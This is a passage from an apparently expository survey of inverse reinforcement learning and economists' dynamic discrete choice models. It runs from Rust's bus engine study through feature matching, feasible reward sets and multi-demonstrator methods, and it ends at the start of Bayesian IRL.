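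Obermayer and Muckler asked what human operators optimise when they steer a vehicle or track a target. They computed cost weights from published mathematical models of such operators. Some of the models did not fit the theory, and the results were inconclusive, although some trends were consistent with operators who optimise.

### A mechanic who does not follow a threshold

Kalman could start from a known control law, but an economist has only records of choices, which vary more than a model of optimal behaviour allows. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) dealt with this problem in a study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin.

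Every month Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it. In Rust's model the state is the mileage x since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x), which covers maintenance, fuel and the customer goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it costs a fixed amount plus c(0) and resets the mileage to zero. The cost of lost goodwill was not recorded anywhere, so Rust had to infer c from Zurcher's decisions.

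If mileage is the whole state and costs rise with it, the optimal policy is to replace the engine once it reaches a threshold mileage. Zurcher's records covered 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 and included 124 engine replacements. The mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, so no single threshold could explain all the replacements.

Rust considered it inconsistent to add a random error to the predicted choice, because Zurcher would then optimise in the model but depart from the optimum at random in its statistical version. Rust instead added a shock ε(a) to the reward of each action, which Zurcher sees before he chooses but the statistician never sees. For example, a mechanic might hear that an engine is running badly while the odometer shows nothing unusual. Zurcher's choices are then exactly optimal given what he knows, and look random only to the statistician.

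Rust kept the calculation manageable by assuming that the shocks carry no information about future mileage and that, given the mileage, each month's shocks are independent of the previous month's. He called this a strong assumption. It fails, for example, if an engine that runs badly in March still runs badly in April.

### From Gumbel shocks to the softmax rule

The remaining choice is the distribution of the shocks. Rust used the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution, because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable. A Gumbel shock with mean zero and scale τ is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/τ − c)), where c is about 0.577.

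Let Q(s,a) be the value of action a without its current shock, when the agent will also see and use its future shocks. The agent takes the action with the largest total Q(s,a) + ε(a). Since the shocks are independent, the probability that every total is below x is a product:

Π_a exp(−e^(−(x−Q(s,a))/τ − c)) = exp(−Z e^(−x/τ − c)), with Z = Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

This is the formula for a single shock, moved up by τ log Z. The best total therefore has mean τ log Z, which is the value of the state before the agent sees the shocks:

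V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

For the choice probabilities, take the density of action a's total at x and multiply it by the probability that all the other totals are below x. The result is exp(Q(s,a)/τ)/Z times the density of the best total. Integrating over x leaves the softmax rule, which economists call multinomial logit:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

Putting V into the definition of Q gives the smoothed Bellman equation:

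Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/τ), with the first sum running over next states s′.

This equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason as Bellman's original, and becomes the original as τ shrinks to zero. The scale τ is the temperature. A soft-optimal agent, which has an entropy bonus instead of shocks, obeys the same two equations.

In the two-room example with τ = 1, the solution is V(1) = 1.765 and V(2) = 2.462.

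| State and action | Reward | Q | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 0 | 0.882 | 0.414 |
| (1, switch) | 0 | 1.231 | 0.586 |
| (2, stay) | 1 | 2.231 | 0.794 |
| (2, switch) | 0 | 0.882 | 0.206 |

The values exceed the earlier 1 and 2 because the person can take whichever action has the better shock. Even if all four rewards were zero, this freedom would be worth 1.386. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same temperature would ignore this added value, choose using Q∗, and leave the cold room with probability 0.622 instead of 0.586.

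### What the bus records showed

Rust estimated the costs by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In his nested fixed point algorithm, an inner loop solves the smoothed Bellman equation for the current guess at the parameters, and an outer loop changes the guess to raise the likelihood. With mileage divided into 90 intervals, one evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

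He fitted the model to the 104 newest buses. For the 37 bought in 1975, assuming that operating costs rise in proportion to mileage, he estimated a replacement cost of 10.07 and a rise in monthly operating cost of 0.0023 for every 5,000 miles. Both numbers are in units of τ, because costs can be inferred from choices only relative to the size of the shocks. The actual replacement cost in Zurcher's accounts was $7,513, so one unit is about $746 and the monthly operating cost rose by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. The same calculation gives about $3.90 for the newer buses. This would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, although each replacement cost about a quarter more. However, the estimate for the newer buses is imprecise, with a standard error more than a third of its size.

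Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. A myopic model, with γ = 0, fitted the 1975 buses nearly as well as one with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, but only with operating costs that rose about 31 times as fast. Choices alone could not have separated these two explanations, so the test relied on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line. Even then, the evidence against myopia was modest. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, pointed out that Rust had described a p-value of 0.053 as a clear rejection of myopia, and obtained 0.078 after correcting errors in the data and the code. The published version of the paper reports only modest changes to the estimates and essentially the same p-values as Rust's.

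### Reading values from choice probabilities

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the model for every guess, in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993). The softmax rule has the same denominator for every action in a state, so it cancels when one compares two actions:

τ [log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

An observer can estimate the probabilities by counting choices and calculate the differences in Q directly from them. In the cold room, log(0.586/0.414) = 0.348, which matches the difference between 1.231 and 0.882 in the table, up to rounding. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer needs to solve only a few linear systems, once, before searching for the weights. However, Rawat and Rust note that errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward, which makes this method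 less precise than the nested algorithm. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 that repeating the procedure with updated probabilities gives the same estimate as the nested algorithm, if the procedure converges.

An optimal agent's choice shows only that one action is at least as good as another, whereas the frequencies of a softmax agent's choices also show how much better it is. The size of this gap depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks, so the same frequencies would imply different gaps if the shocks were normally distributed.

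But even perfect knowledge of the frequencies gives only the differences between Q-values in each state, not their levels. Adding 5 to both Q-values in the warm room leaves the choices there unchanged. An MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|·|A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy contains only |S|(|A|−1) free numbers, one too few for each state.

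Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar described this gap exactly in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). The softmax rule implies Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log π(a|s), and substituting this into the definition of Q gives

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Any function V of the state can go into this formula, and each one gives a reward that explains the observed policy perfectly. Any two such rewards therefore differ only by potential shaping. With V = 0, the reward is τ log π(a|s), and the agent appears to choose each action only for its immediate reward.

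### Fixing one reward per state

The usual remedy in economics is to choose one "anchor" action in each state and assume that its reward is known. This supplies the missing |S| numbers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the recovery in steps. For an anchor action a_s with reward 0, the formula above becomes

V(s) = −τ log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a_s) V(s′).

These are linear equations with one unknown per state. Once V is known, the formula gives every other reward.

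If the observer of the two rooms correctly assumes that walking through the door has reward 0 in both directions, the equations are V(1) = 0.534 + ½V(2) and V(2) = 1.579 + ½V(1). Their solution is (1.765, 2.462). The remaining rewards are then 0 for staying in the cold room and 1 for staying in the warm one, which are the true values.

Another observer might find it more natural to anchor on "stay", setting its reward to 0. This assumption is false in the warm room, where staying is worth 1. The same choice probabilities then give r = (0, 1, 0, −2). This reward still reproduces the choices exactly, but it implies that the person gets no pleasure from sitting in the warm room, enjoys walking in and hates walking out.

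The mistake appears only if the environment changes. Suppose the door jams, so that "switch" in the cold room leaves the person there. Under the true reward, pushing the door and sitting still are now equally good, and the person does each half the time. Under the false reward, each push still earns a reward of 1, so the observer predicts that the person will push the jammed door 73 percent of the time.

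This bears on a disagreement about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust describe it as far from innocuous. Both are right, because an anchor never makes the observed behaviour harder to explain, but using the recovered reward in a new environment relies on the anchor being true.

Sometimes there is a good argument for a particular anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers can always stop, and it is reasonable to assume that stopping brings zero reward from then on. With this anchor, the researchers could separate the pleasure of the current episode from the anticipation of later ones, and use simulations to work out which episodes the publisher should give away.

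### The same model in two fields

Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust find that it and IRL have converged on nearly the same mathematics. Economists attribute apparent randomness in behaviour to things the agent can see but the economist cannot, whereas IRL researchers usually attribute it to a preference for varied behaviour. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. Behavioural data cannot show which explanation is right, because Kang proves that the two models produce the same distribution of trajectories when their scales match.

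Some evidence suggests that the economists' assumptions can be good enough for prediction. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments, one in the study of serial fiction, in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would behave.

Recent work has made it possible to recover rewards in much larger problems. Both Rust's algorithm and Hotz and Miller's method need the transition function, which is hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids estimating it separately. A classifier first learns log π(a|s) from the recorded choices. A series of regressions on the recorded transitions then solves a linear equation similar to Kang's, and a short formula turns the solution into rewards. The method, GenPQR, also lets the observer anchor the rewards by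 fixing the average over several actions instead of the reward of one.

In simulations with 200 trajectories, where the anchor action made up 16 percent of transitions, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of its solution from anchor transitions alone. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. The simulations were built so that the anchor assumption held, so they test how well the methods estimate a reward when the normalisation is correct.

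Another experiment replaced the assumed anchor with data. A second sample contained states and outcomes but not actions, which was enough to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 trajectories in that sample, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used the anchor. A hospital might obtain such a sample from past patients' outcomes under standard care.

Comparing policies in the original environment doesn't require an anchor, because every reward in Magnac and Thesmar's family gives the same difference in return between any two policies. All of these methods need the agent to take every action at least occasionally. GenPQR's error bound grows as the rarest action becomes less likely, and if the agent never chooses a suboptimal action, log π(a|s) is minus infinity for every action it rejects.

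## Rewards that make observed behaviour optimal, 2000 to 2006, and the later return to sets

An agent that always acts optimally shows which action is best in each state but not how much worse the others are. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observer knows such an agent's policy, and they described every reward that makes that policy optimal. For the next few years, researchers mostly asked which of these rewards to pick. From 2021, some returned to studying the whole set.

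### An inequality for every rejected action

Ng and Russell's basic result concerns a reward R that depends only on the state. Let a₁ stand for the policy's own action in each state, P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under those actions, and Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The present reward is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better next state on average. This means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state, or

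(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

For the person who walks to the warm room and stays there, both rows of this condition reduce to R(2) ≥ R(1), which means the reward in the warm room must be at least as high as the reward in the cold one.

The zero reward always passes, because it makes the left side zero for every policy. Any reward that is the same in every state also passes. An observer who only looks for a reward that makes the behaviour optimal can therefore find one that does not explain the behaviour.

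The same reasoning works when rewards depend on the action too. Under the policy with occupancy measure B, V(2) = 2r(2,stay) and V(1) = r(1,switch) + r(2,stay). Comparing these with the values of staying in state 1 and of switching in state 2 gives two conditions:

- (r(1,switch) + r(2,stay))/2 ≥ r(1,stay),
- 3r(2,stay) ≥ r(1,switch) + 2r(2,switch).

The first is also the condition for B's return to be at least as high as A's, and the second is the condition for B's return to be at least as high as C's.

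### The cone at corner B

A plot of the triangle of occupancy measures shows these conditions geometrically. The horizontal axis is the share of time spent staying in the cold room, and the vertical axis is the share spent staying in the warm room. A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1/2) and C at (0, 0). Two axes are enough because the flow constraints fix the two remaining frequencies.

Each reward gives an arrow pointing in the direction where the return rises fastest. For r = (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄), the arrow goes r₁ − (2r₂ + r₄)/3 to the right and r₃ − (r₂ + 2r₄)/3 upwards. The best corner is the one furthest in the arrow's direction.

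| Reward | Arrow (right, up) | Best corners |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | B |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2, −1) | (0, 1) | B |
| (0, 1, 0, −2) | (0, 1) | B |
| (1/2, 0, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1) | A and B |
| (0, 3, 1, 0) | (−2, 0) | B and C |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | A, B and C |

B is optimal for every arrow that points between straight left and two up for one right. These directions form the normal cone at B, and its two limits are perpendicular to the edges that meet at B. If an arrow turns past the right-hand limit, A becomes the best corner, and if it turns past the left-hand limit, C does.

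The first three rewards have the same arrow because they differ only by potential shaping. Optimal behaviour shows only that the arrow lies somewhere in the cone.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate Ng and Russell's result as a formula that generates the whole set. In the notation of discounted MDPs, it is

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a),

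where V is any function of the state, and A(s,a) is zero for the expert's actions and any nonnegative number for the others. The formula for softmax agents had the same shape, with τ log π(a|s) in place of −A(s,a). A softmax agent's choices fix that term, but an optimal agent's choices fix only its sign. For the true reward of the two-room example, V is V∗ and the penalties are the slacks of the linear programme.

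### Picking one reward by margin and sparsity

Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from other policies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes the two rules they combined. The first maximises the difference in value between the policy's action and the next best one, summed over all states. A limit on the size of the rewards stops this sum from growing without end. The second subtracts from the sum λ times the total of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules fit in a linear programme, which a standard solver can solve.

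In the two-room example with four separate rewards, the total margin is 2r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) − r(2,switch). If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is (−1, 0, 1, −1) for λ between 0 and 1, (0, 0, 1, 0) for λ between 1 and 2, and the zero reward again for λ above 2.

The middle range gives exactly the true reward, but only because the true reward is sparse. If the person's true reward were (0, 1/2, 1/2, −1), the behaviour would be the same, and the method would return the same answer. Margin and sparsity are guesses about what rewards are usually like, and Ng and Russell presented them as heuristics.

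Their last algorithm requires only trajectories from the expert's policy, not the policy itself. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed. Starting from a random policy, it looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats the search with that policy included. Abbeel and Ng developed this loop into a method with a performance guarantee.

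### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is w∗·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights in w∗ sum to at most one. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The expected return of π is then w∗·μ(π). An observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recorded trajectories. The algorithm runs as follows.

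1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with Euclidean length at most one, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Add its feature expectations to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, with the expert on one side and the earlier policies on the other. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs only projections onto lines.

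When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. If the closest mixture were more than ε away, the direction from it to the expert would give a margin above ε, and the algorithm would have continued. To follow a mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it.

This is enough to guarantee good behaviour. Let μ̃ be the mixture's feature expectations. The difference in return between the mixture and the expert is

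|w∗·μ̃ − w∗·μ_E| = |w∗·(μ̃ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w∗‖₂ ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1·ε = ε.

The first inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w∗ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

The proof doesn't use the value of w∗. It holds for all weights of length at most one at the same time, so the agent's return is within ε of the expert's whichever of these weights define the expert's reward. The expert doesn't need to be optimal either, and if the expert's return is low, the agent's will be too. By mixing A, B and C, an agent can match even the person who flips a coin in both rooms, although no reward makes that behaviour the only optimal one.

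The weights found along the way can be quite arbitrary. With one feature for each state-action pair, the scaled feature expectations are the occupancy measure. If the expert follows B and the first policy is A, step 2 gives the weights (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41, 0). If the first policy is C instead, it gives (0, −0.27, 0.80, −0.53). In both cases the next optimal policy is B and the algorithm stops. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* accordingly treats the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far.

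If the door jams again, the first set of weights predicts that the person will push forever, and the second predicts that the person will sit still.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of iterations is at most of order k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)). A sample of 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) recorded trajectories is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. Neither number depends on the number of states. With 15 features (k = 15), an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and δ = 0.05, the second formula gives about 19,000 trajectories.

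In practice, far fewer trajectories sufficed. One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 square regions, a few of which carried rewards. Moves failed 30 percent of the time and went in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, while copying the expert's action in each recorded state and acting at random elsewhere took many more. It helped that the expert's true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features supplied to the algorithm.

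In the other experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. In the "nasty" style, which involved trying to hit other cars, the demonstrator's collision feature was 0.117 and the learned driver's was 0.133, but the learned driver kept to the right lane 58 percent of the time, against the demonstrator's 47 percent. All five styles were recognisable in the learned driving, although a person chose the final policy from the algorithm's list by looking at the results.

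The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the nasty driver. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the weights were −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left, although nothing in that style implies a preference for left over right. Abbeel and Ng say that the theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

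### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching returns a list or a mixture of policies for one environment, but robot navigation needs a single reward that works on new maps. A designer can easily draw a good route on a map but will find it hard to say how much worse grass is than gravel. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned such a reward from routes drawn on several maps at once.

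Their method requires each demonstrated route to beat every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. The designer supplies a loss l(s,a), which might charge 1 for each place that the teacher did not visit. For a demonstration with occupancy measure d_E, the constraint is

r·d_E + ζ ≥ r·d + l·d for every possible occupancy measure d,

where r is a weighted sum of features. The slack ζ allows the demonstration to fall short, at a price. The method minimises the squared length of the weights plus the price of the slack. The zero reward no longer passes for free, because it needs a slack as large as the greatest possible loss.

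Quadratic programming can solve this, but Ratliff and colleagues used a simpler procedure that works with any fast route planner. It adds the loss to the current reward, computes the best route and compares it with the teacher's. The weights then change in proportion to the difference between the two routes' feature totals. Adding the loss raises the reward of the wrong places during training, so the weights have to favour the teacher's route strongly enough to offset it.

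Ratliff and colleagues taught a planner two opposite behaviours from colour satellite images, using one demonstrated route for each. Trained on a route along a road, the planner followed roads in a different part of the map, while training on a route under cover made it keep to the trees. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move from laser data. It predicted 70 to 85 percent of single moves correctly, but its complete paths matched the teacher's poorly.

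In the two-room example, let the loss be 1 for each state-action pair the demonstrator never visits. If the demonstration is B, the shortest reward vector that needs no slack is (−0.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2), which is another member of the set of rewards that make B optimal.

The method has difficulty with noisy demonstrators because it can treat their mistakes as preferences. The earlier agent that stays in the cold room for three steps before moving to the warm one has an occupancy measure of 7/8 of A plus 1/8 of B, so its return is the same weighted average of the returns of A and B. This average can be at least as high as both returns only if they are equal. The shortest reward without slack is then (0.1, −0.2, 0.4, −0.3), under which always staying in the cold room is as good as moving.

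The method does even worse with the person who flips a coin in both rooms. That person visits all four pairs, so the loss is zero everywhere and the method returns the zero reward. A different loss or a smaller penalty on slack would change these results, but the designer would have to know in advance which choices were mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) responded to this kind of noisy and imperfect data, and uses entropy instead of margin as its criterion.

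### Estimating the whole set

All of these methods return a single reward, and the jammed door example shows how much can depend on which one. The alternative is to report every reward that fits the observed behaviour, now called the feasible reward set, and let whoever needs a single reward choose from it. Ng and Russell's inequalities already give this set if the observer knows the policy and the environment exactly, but with limited data, errors in the estimated transitions shift its boundaries.

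Suppose the door out of the cold room sticks one time in five, but the observer's recordings happen to show it opening every time. With a reward of x for staying in the cold room and 1 for staying in the warm one, moving is optimal only if x is at most 4/9, but the observer's inequalities, based on these recordings, allow any x up to 1/2.

Early results on how much data IRL needs were about finding a single valid reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method that succeeds with on the order of n² log(nk) samples, for n states and k actions. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that every method needs at least on the order of n log n samples, which left a gap of roughly a factor of n between the two bounds.

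In 2021, Metelli and colleagues set out to estimate the whole set of rewards. According to Zhao and colleagues, this was the first study of how many samples that takes, assuming the learner can query a simulator about any state and action. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues added lower bounds and measures of distance between sets of rewards. One of these, the Hausdorff distance, is small when every reward in the estimated set has a close neighbour in the true set, and vice versa.

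Few observers have such a simulator. Zhao and colleagues proved the first guarantees for ordinary recorded data. The number of trajectories required grows polynomially with the size of the MDP and with how poorly the recordings cover the relevant behaviour. Their estimated rewards are deliberately pessimistic, never exceeding the true ones, because a planner would steer towards a rarely visited state if its reward were overestimated. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in this sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

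Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, found a problem with Metelli and colleagues' definition of the set, which required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including those it never reaches. Suppose the expert stays in the cold room for ever because staying there has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. In the warm room, the optimal action would be to leave. If the expert's policy is to stay in the warm room too, the old definition rules out the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), although that reward explains everything the expert does. Lazzati and colleagues only require the policy to achieve the best return from the start.

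Recorded data also contain no information about where untried actions lead, so Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition function compatible with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The true set includes the inner set and lies within the outer one.

Someone who has only watched B, for example, does not know where "stay" leads in the cold room. With the reward (1/4, 0, 1, 0), "stay" would be the better choice there if it led to the warm room, so this reward is in the outer set but not the inner one. With 0.6 instead of 1/4, no possible destination makes B optimal, so the reward is in neither set.

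Their algorithm PIRLO widens the outer set and narrows the inner one to allow for sampling error, so both inclusions hold with high probability. A designer can then check a handwritten reward against an expert's recordings. A reward outside the outer set conflicts with the behaviour, and one inside the inner set is safe to accept as an explanation.

However, the set of rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal is hard to estimate in large environments. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that the amount of data needed still depends on the number of states in linear MDPs, whose transitions have a simple structure, even under some further regularity assumptions. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee avoids this dependence because their method does not try to recover the expert's reward.

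### The average of the set

To act in a new environment, an agent must still choose one policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the available methods into three groups. Some pick any reward in the set, which may not be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards in the set, but this can be overly cautious and slow to compute. The rest minimise the average loss over the set.

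A policy's loss under reward r is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is linear in r, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid.

The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no average until one limits it, and the average depends on the limit chosen. Lazzati and Metelli show that a natural choice, letting every reward vary uniformly between −1 and 1, favours some policies before one sees any data. In the two-room example, a reward drawn this way makes "stay in both rooms" optimal with probability 15/108 (14 percent) and each of the other three deterministic policies optimal with probability 31/108 (29 percent). Lazzati and Metelli construct limits that give all deterministic policies equal weight, derive a formula for the centroid, and estimate it from recorded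 demonstrations. They do the same for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents, whose feasible sets have a different shape.

Averaging can't add information that the behaviour didn't contain. In a simpler limit than theirs, V in the formula above varies evenly around zero and each penalty varies evenly between 0 and 1. The average reward for B is then (−1/2, 0, 0, −1/2). It penalises whatever the person did not do and is zero otherwise, so an agent with this reward keeps pushing the door after it jams.

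### Several imperfect demonstrators

More informative data can shrink the set, and the additional demonstrators do not have to be optimal. Kim and colleagues assume that each of K demonstrators comes with a declared bound ε_k on how far its scaled return falls below the best possible one. A reward r stays in the joint feasible set if there is a function v of the state with

- v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state and action,
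- (1−γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The first line is the constraint from the linear programme for optimal values, so the first term in the second line is at least the best scaled return. The second line therefore holds only if demonstrator k is within ε_k of the optimum. All the constraints are linear in r and v together. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to one, because otherwise dividing r by a large enough number would satisfy any positive bound on the loss.

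In the two-room example, rewards of the form (x, 0, 1−x, 0) split a total of 1 between staying in the cold room and staying in the warm one, and the true reward has x = 0. From an optimal demonstrator with occupancy B, we could infer that x is at most 1/3. The person who flips a coin in the cold room and then stays in the warm one loses 1/6 under the true reward. With 1/6 as the declared bound, this person's data allow x up to 1/2. A second person always leaves the cold room at once but flips a coin in the warm one, which gives d = (0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a loss of 0.3. Adding the second person's data, with 0.3 as the declared bound, lowers the limit on x to 5/12, even though the second person performs worse than the first.

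A new constraint can never enlarge the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues' shrinkage theorem gives a condition under which it must make that set strictly smaller. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, |Z| the number of those pairs, and α the share of the new demonstrator's time spent outside Z. The set of rewards shrinks if the new bound ε′ is below α/|Z|.

The set shrinks because it loses the reward that equals 1/|Z| on every pair in Z and zero elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators never leave Z, so they are optimal under this reward. The newcomer spends a share α of the time outside Z and loses α/|Z|, which is more than ε′ allows. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the example, α/|Z| is 0.2/3, or about 0.07, much less than the declared 0.3, yet the second person still shrinks the set. Kim and colleagues also give an exact condition.

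They define the gap as the largest loss that the truly optimal policy suffers under any reward still in the joint set, and use it to measure how close that set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. Two theorems bound the gap, provided that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward.

Under the first, the gap is at most ‖d − d∗‖₁ + ε, where d∗ is the optimal occupancy measure and (d, ε) is any weighted average of the demonstrators and their bounds. This follows because changing d to d∗ changes the return by at most ‖d − d∗‖₁ when no reward exceeds one. The bound is useful only when the demonstrators are nearly optimal. For the person who flips a coin in the cold room, it is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, which is weak because no scaled return can exceed 1.

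The second theorem replaces closeness with coverage. Call a reward r̃ wrong if d∗ loses more than δ under it. For each wrong reward, the theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that meet two conditions. First, d∗ is optimal under r′, and k's loss under r′ is between ε_k − δ and ε_k. Second, changing the reward from r′ to r̃ raises the return of d∗ by more than that of d_k. Under r̃, demonstrator k then trails d∗ by more than ε_k − δ, and d∗ trails the best policy by more than δ. Demonstrator k's total loss therefore exceeds ε_k, so r̃ violates the constraint. If every wrong reward can be ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ, however poor each demonstrator is individually.

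The guarantee depends on accurate bounds. Loose bounds exclude few rewards, and bounds that are too tight can exclude the true one. For example, if an observer assumes that the person who flips a coin in the cold room is optimal, only rewards that make A and B equally good remain, and the true reward is not among them. In practice nobody may know the right bounds, so Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings, starting with mild values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

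The joint set still contains uninformative rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose a reward from the set by maximising the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse.

They tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals as shortcuts. They recorded 100 trajectories per demonstrator and compared their method with a maximum entropy method that fits one reward to all the data together. They scored each method by the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

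| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

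In the first setting the last demonstrator is optimal, so a good result is less surprising. In the second, no demonstrator knows more than one portal, yet the method still nearly recovers a reward that makes the full route optimal. The maximum entropy method barely improves, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal.

The other test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would get, because most of the calls it learned from were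 wrong. Real annotators are unlikely to divide their knowledge so neatly, and if they all made the same mistake, the rewards that count it as correct would stay in the set.

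## Updating a probability distribution over rewards, 2007 onwards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assigns each reward a probability. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before any observation, and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each recorded action. The resulting probabilities rank the rewards that fit the behaviour, which a feasible reward set does not do. A mistake by the demonstrator can exclude the true reward from a feasible set, but here it only lowers that reward's probability.

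### Prior, likelihood and posterior

For a reward r and recorded data D, Bayes' rule is

p(r|D) = p(D|r) p(r) / p(D).

Here p(r) is the prior and p(r|D) is the posterior, the updated probability. The likelihood p(D|r) is the probability that an agent with reward r would have taken the recorded actions. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed policy, so the likelihood is a product over the recorded state-action pairs:

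p(D|r) = Π exp(Q∗(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q∗(s,b)/τ).

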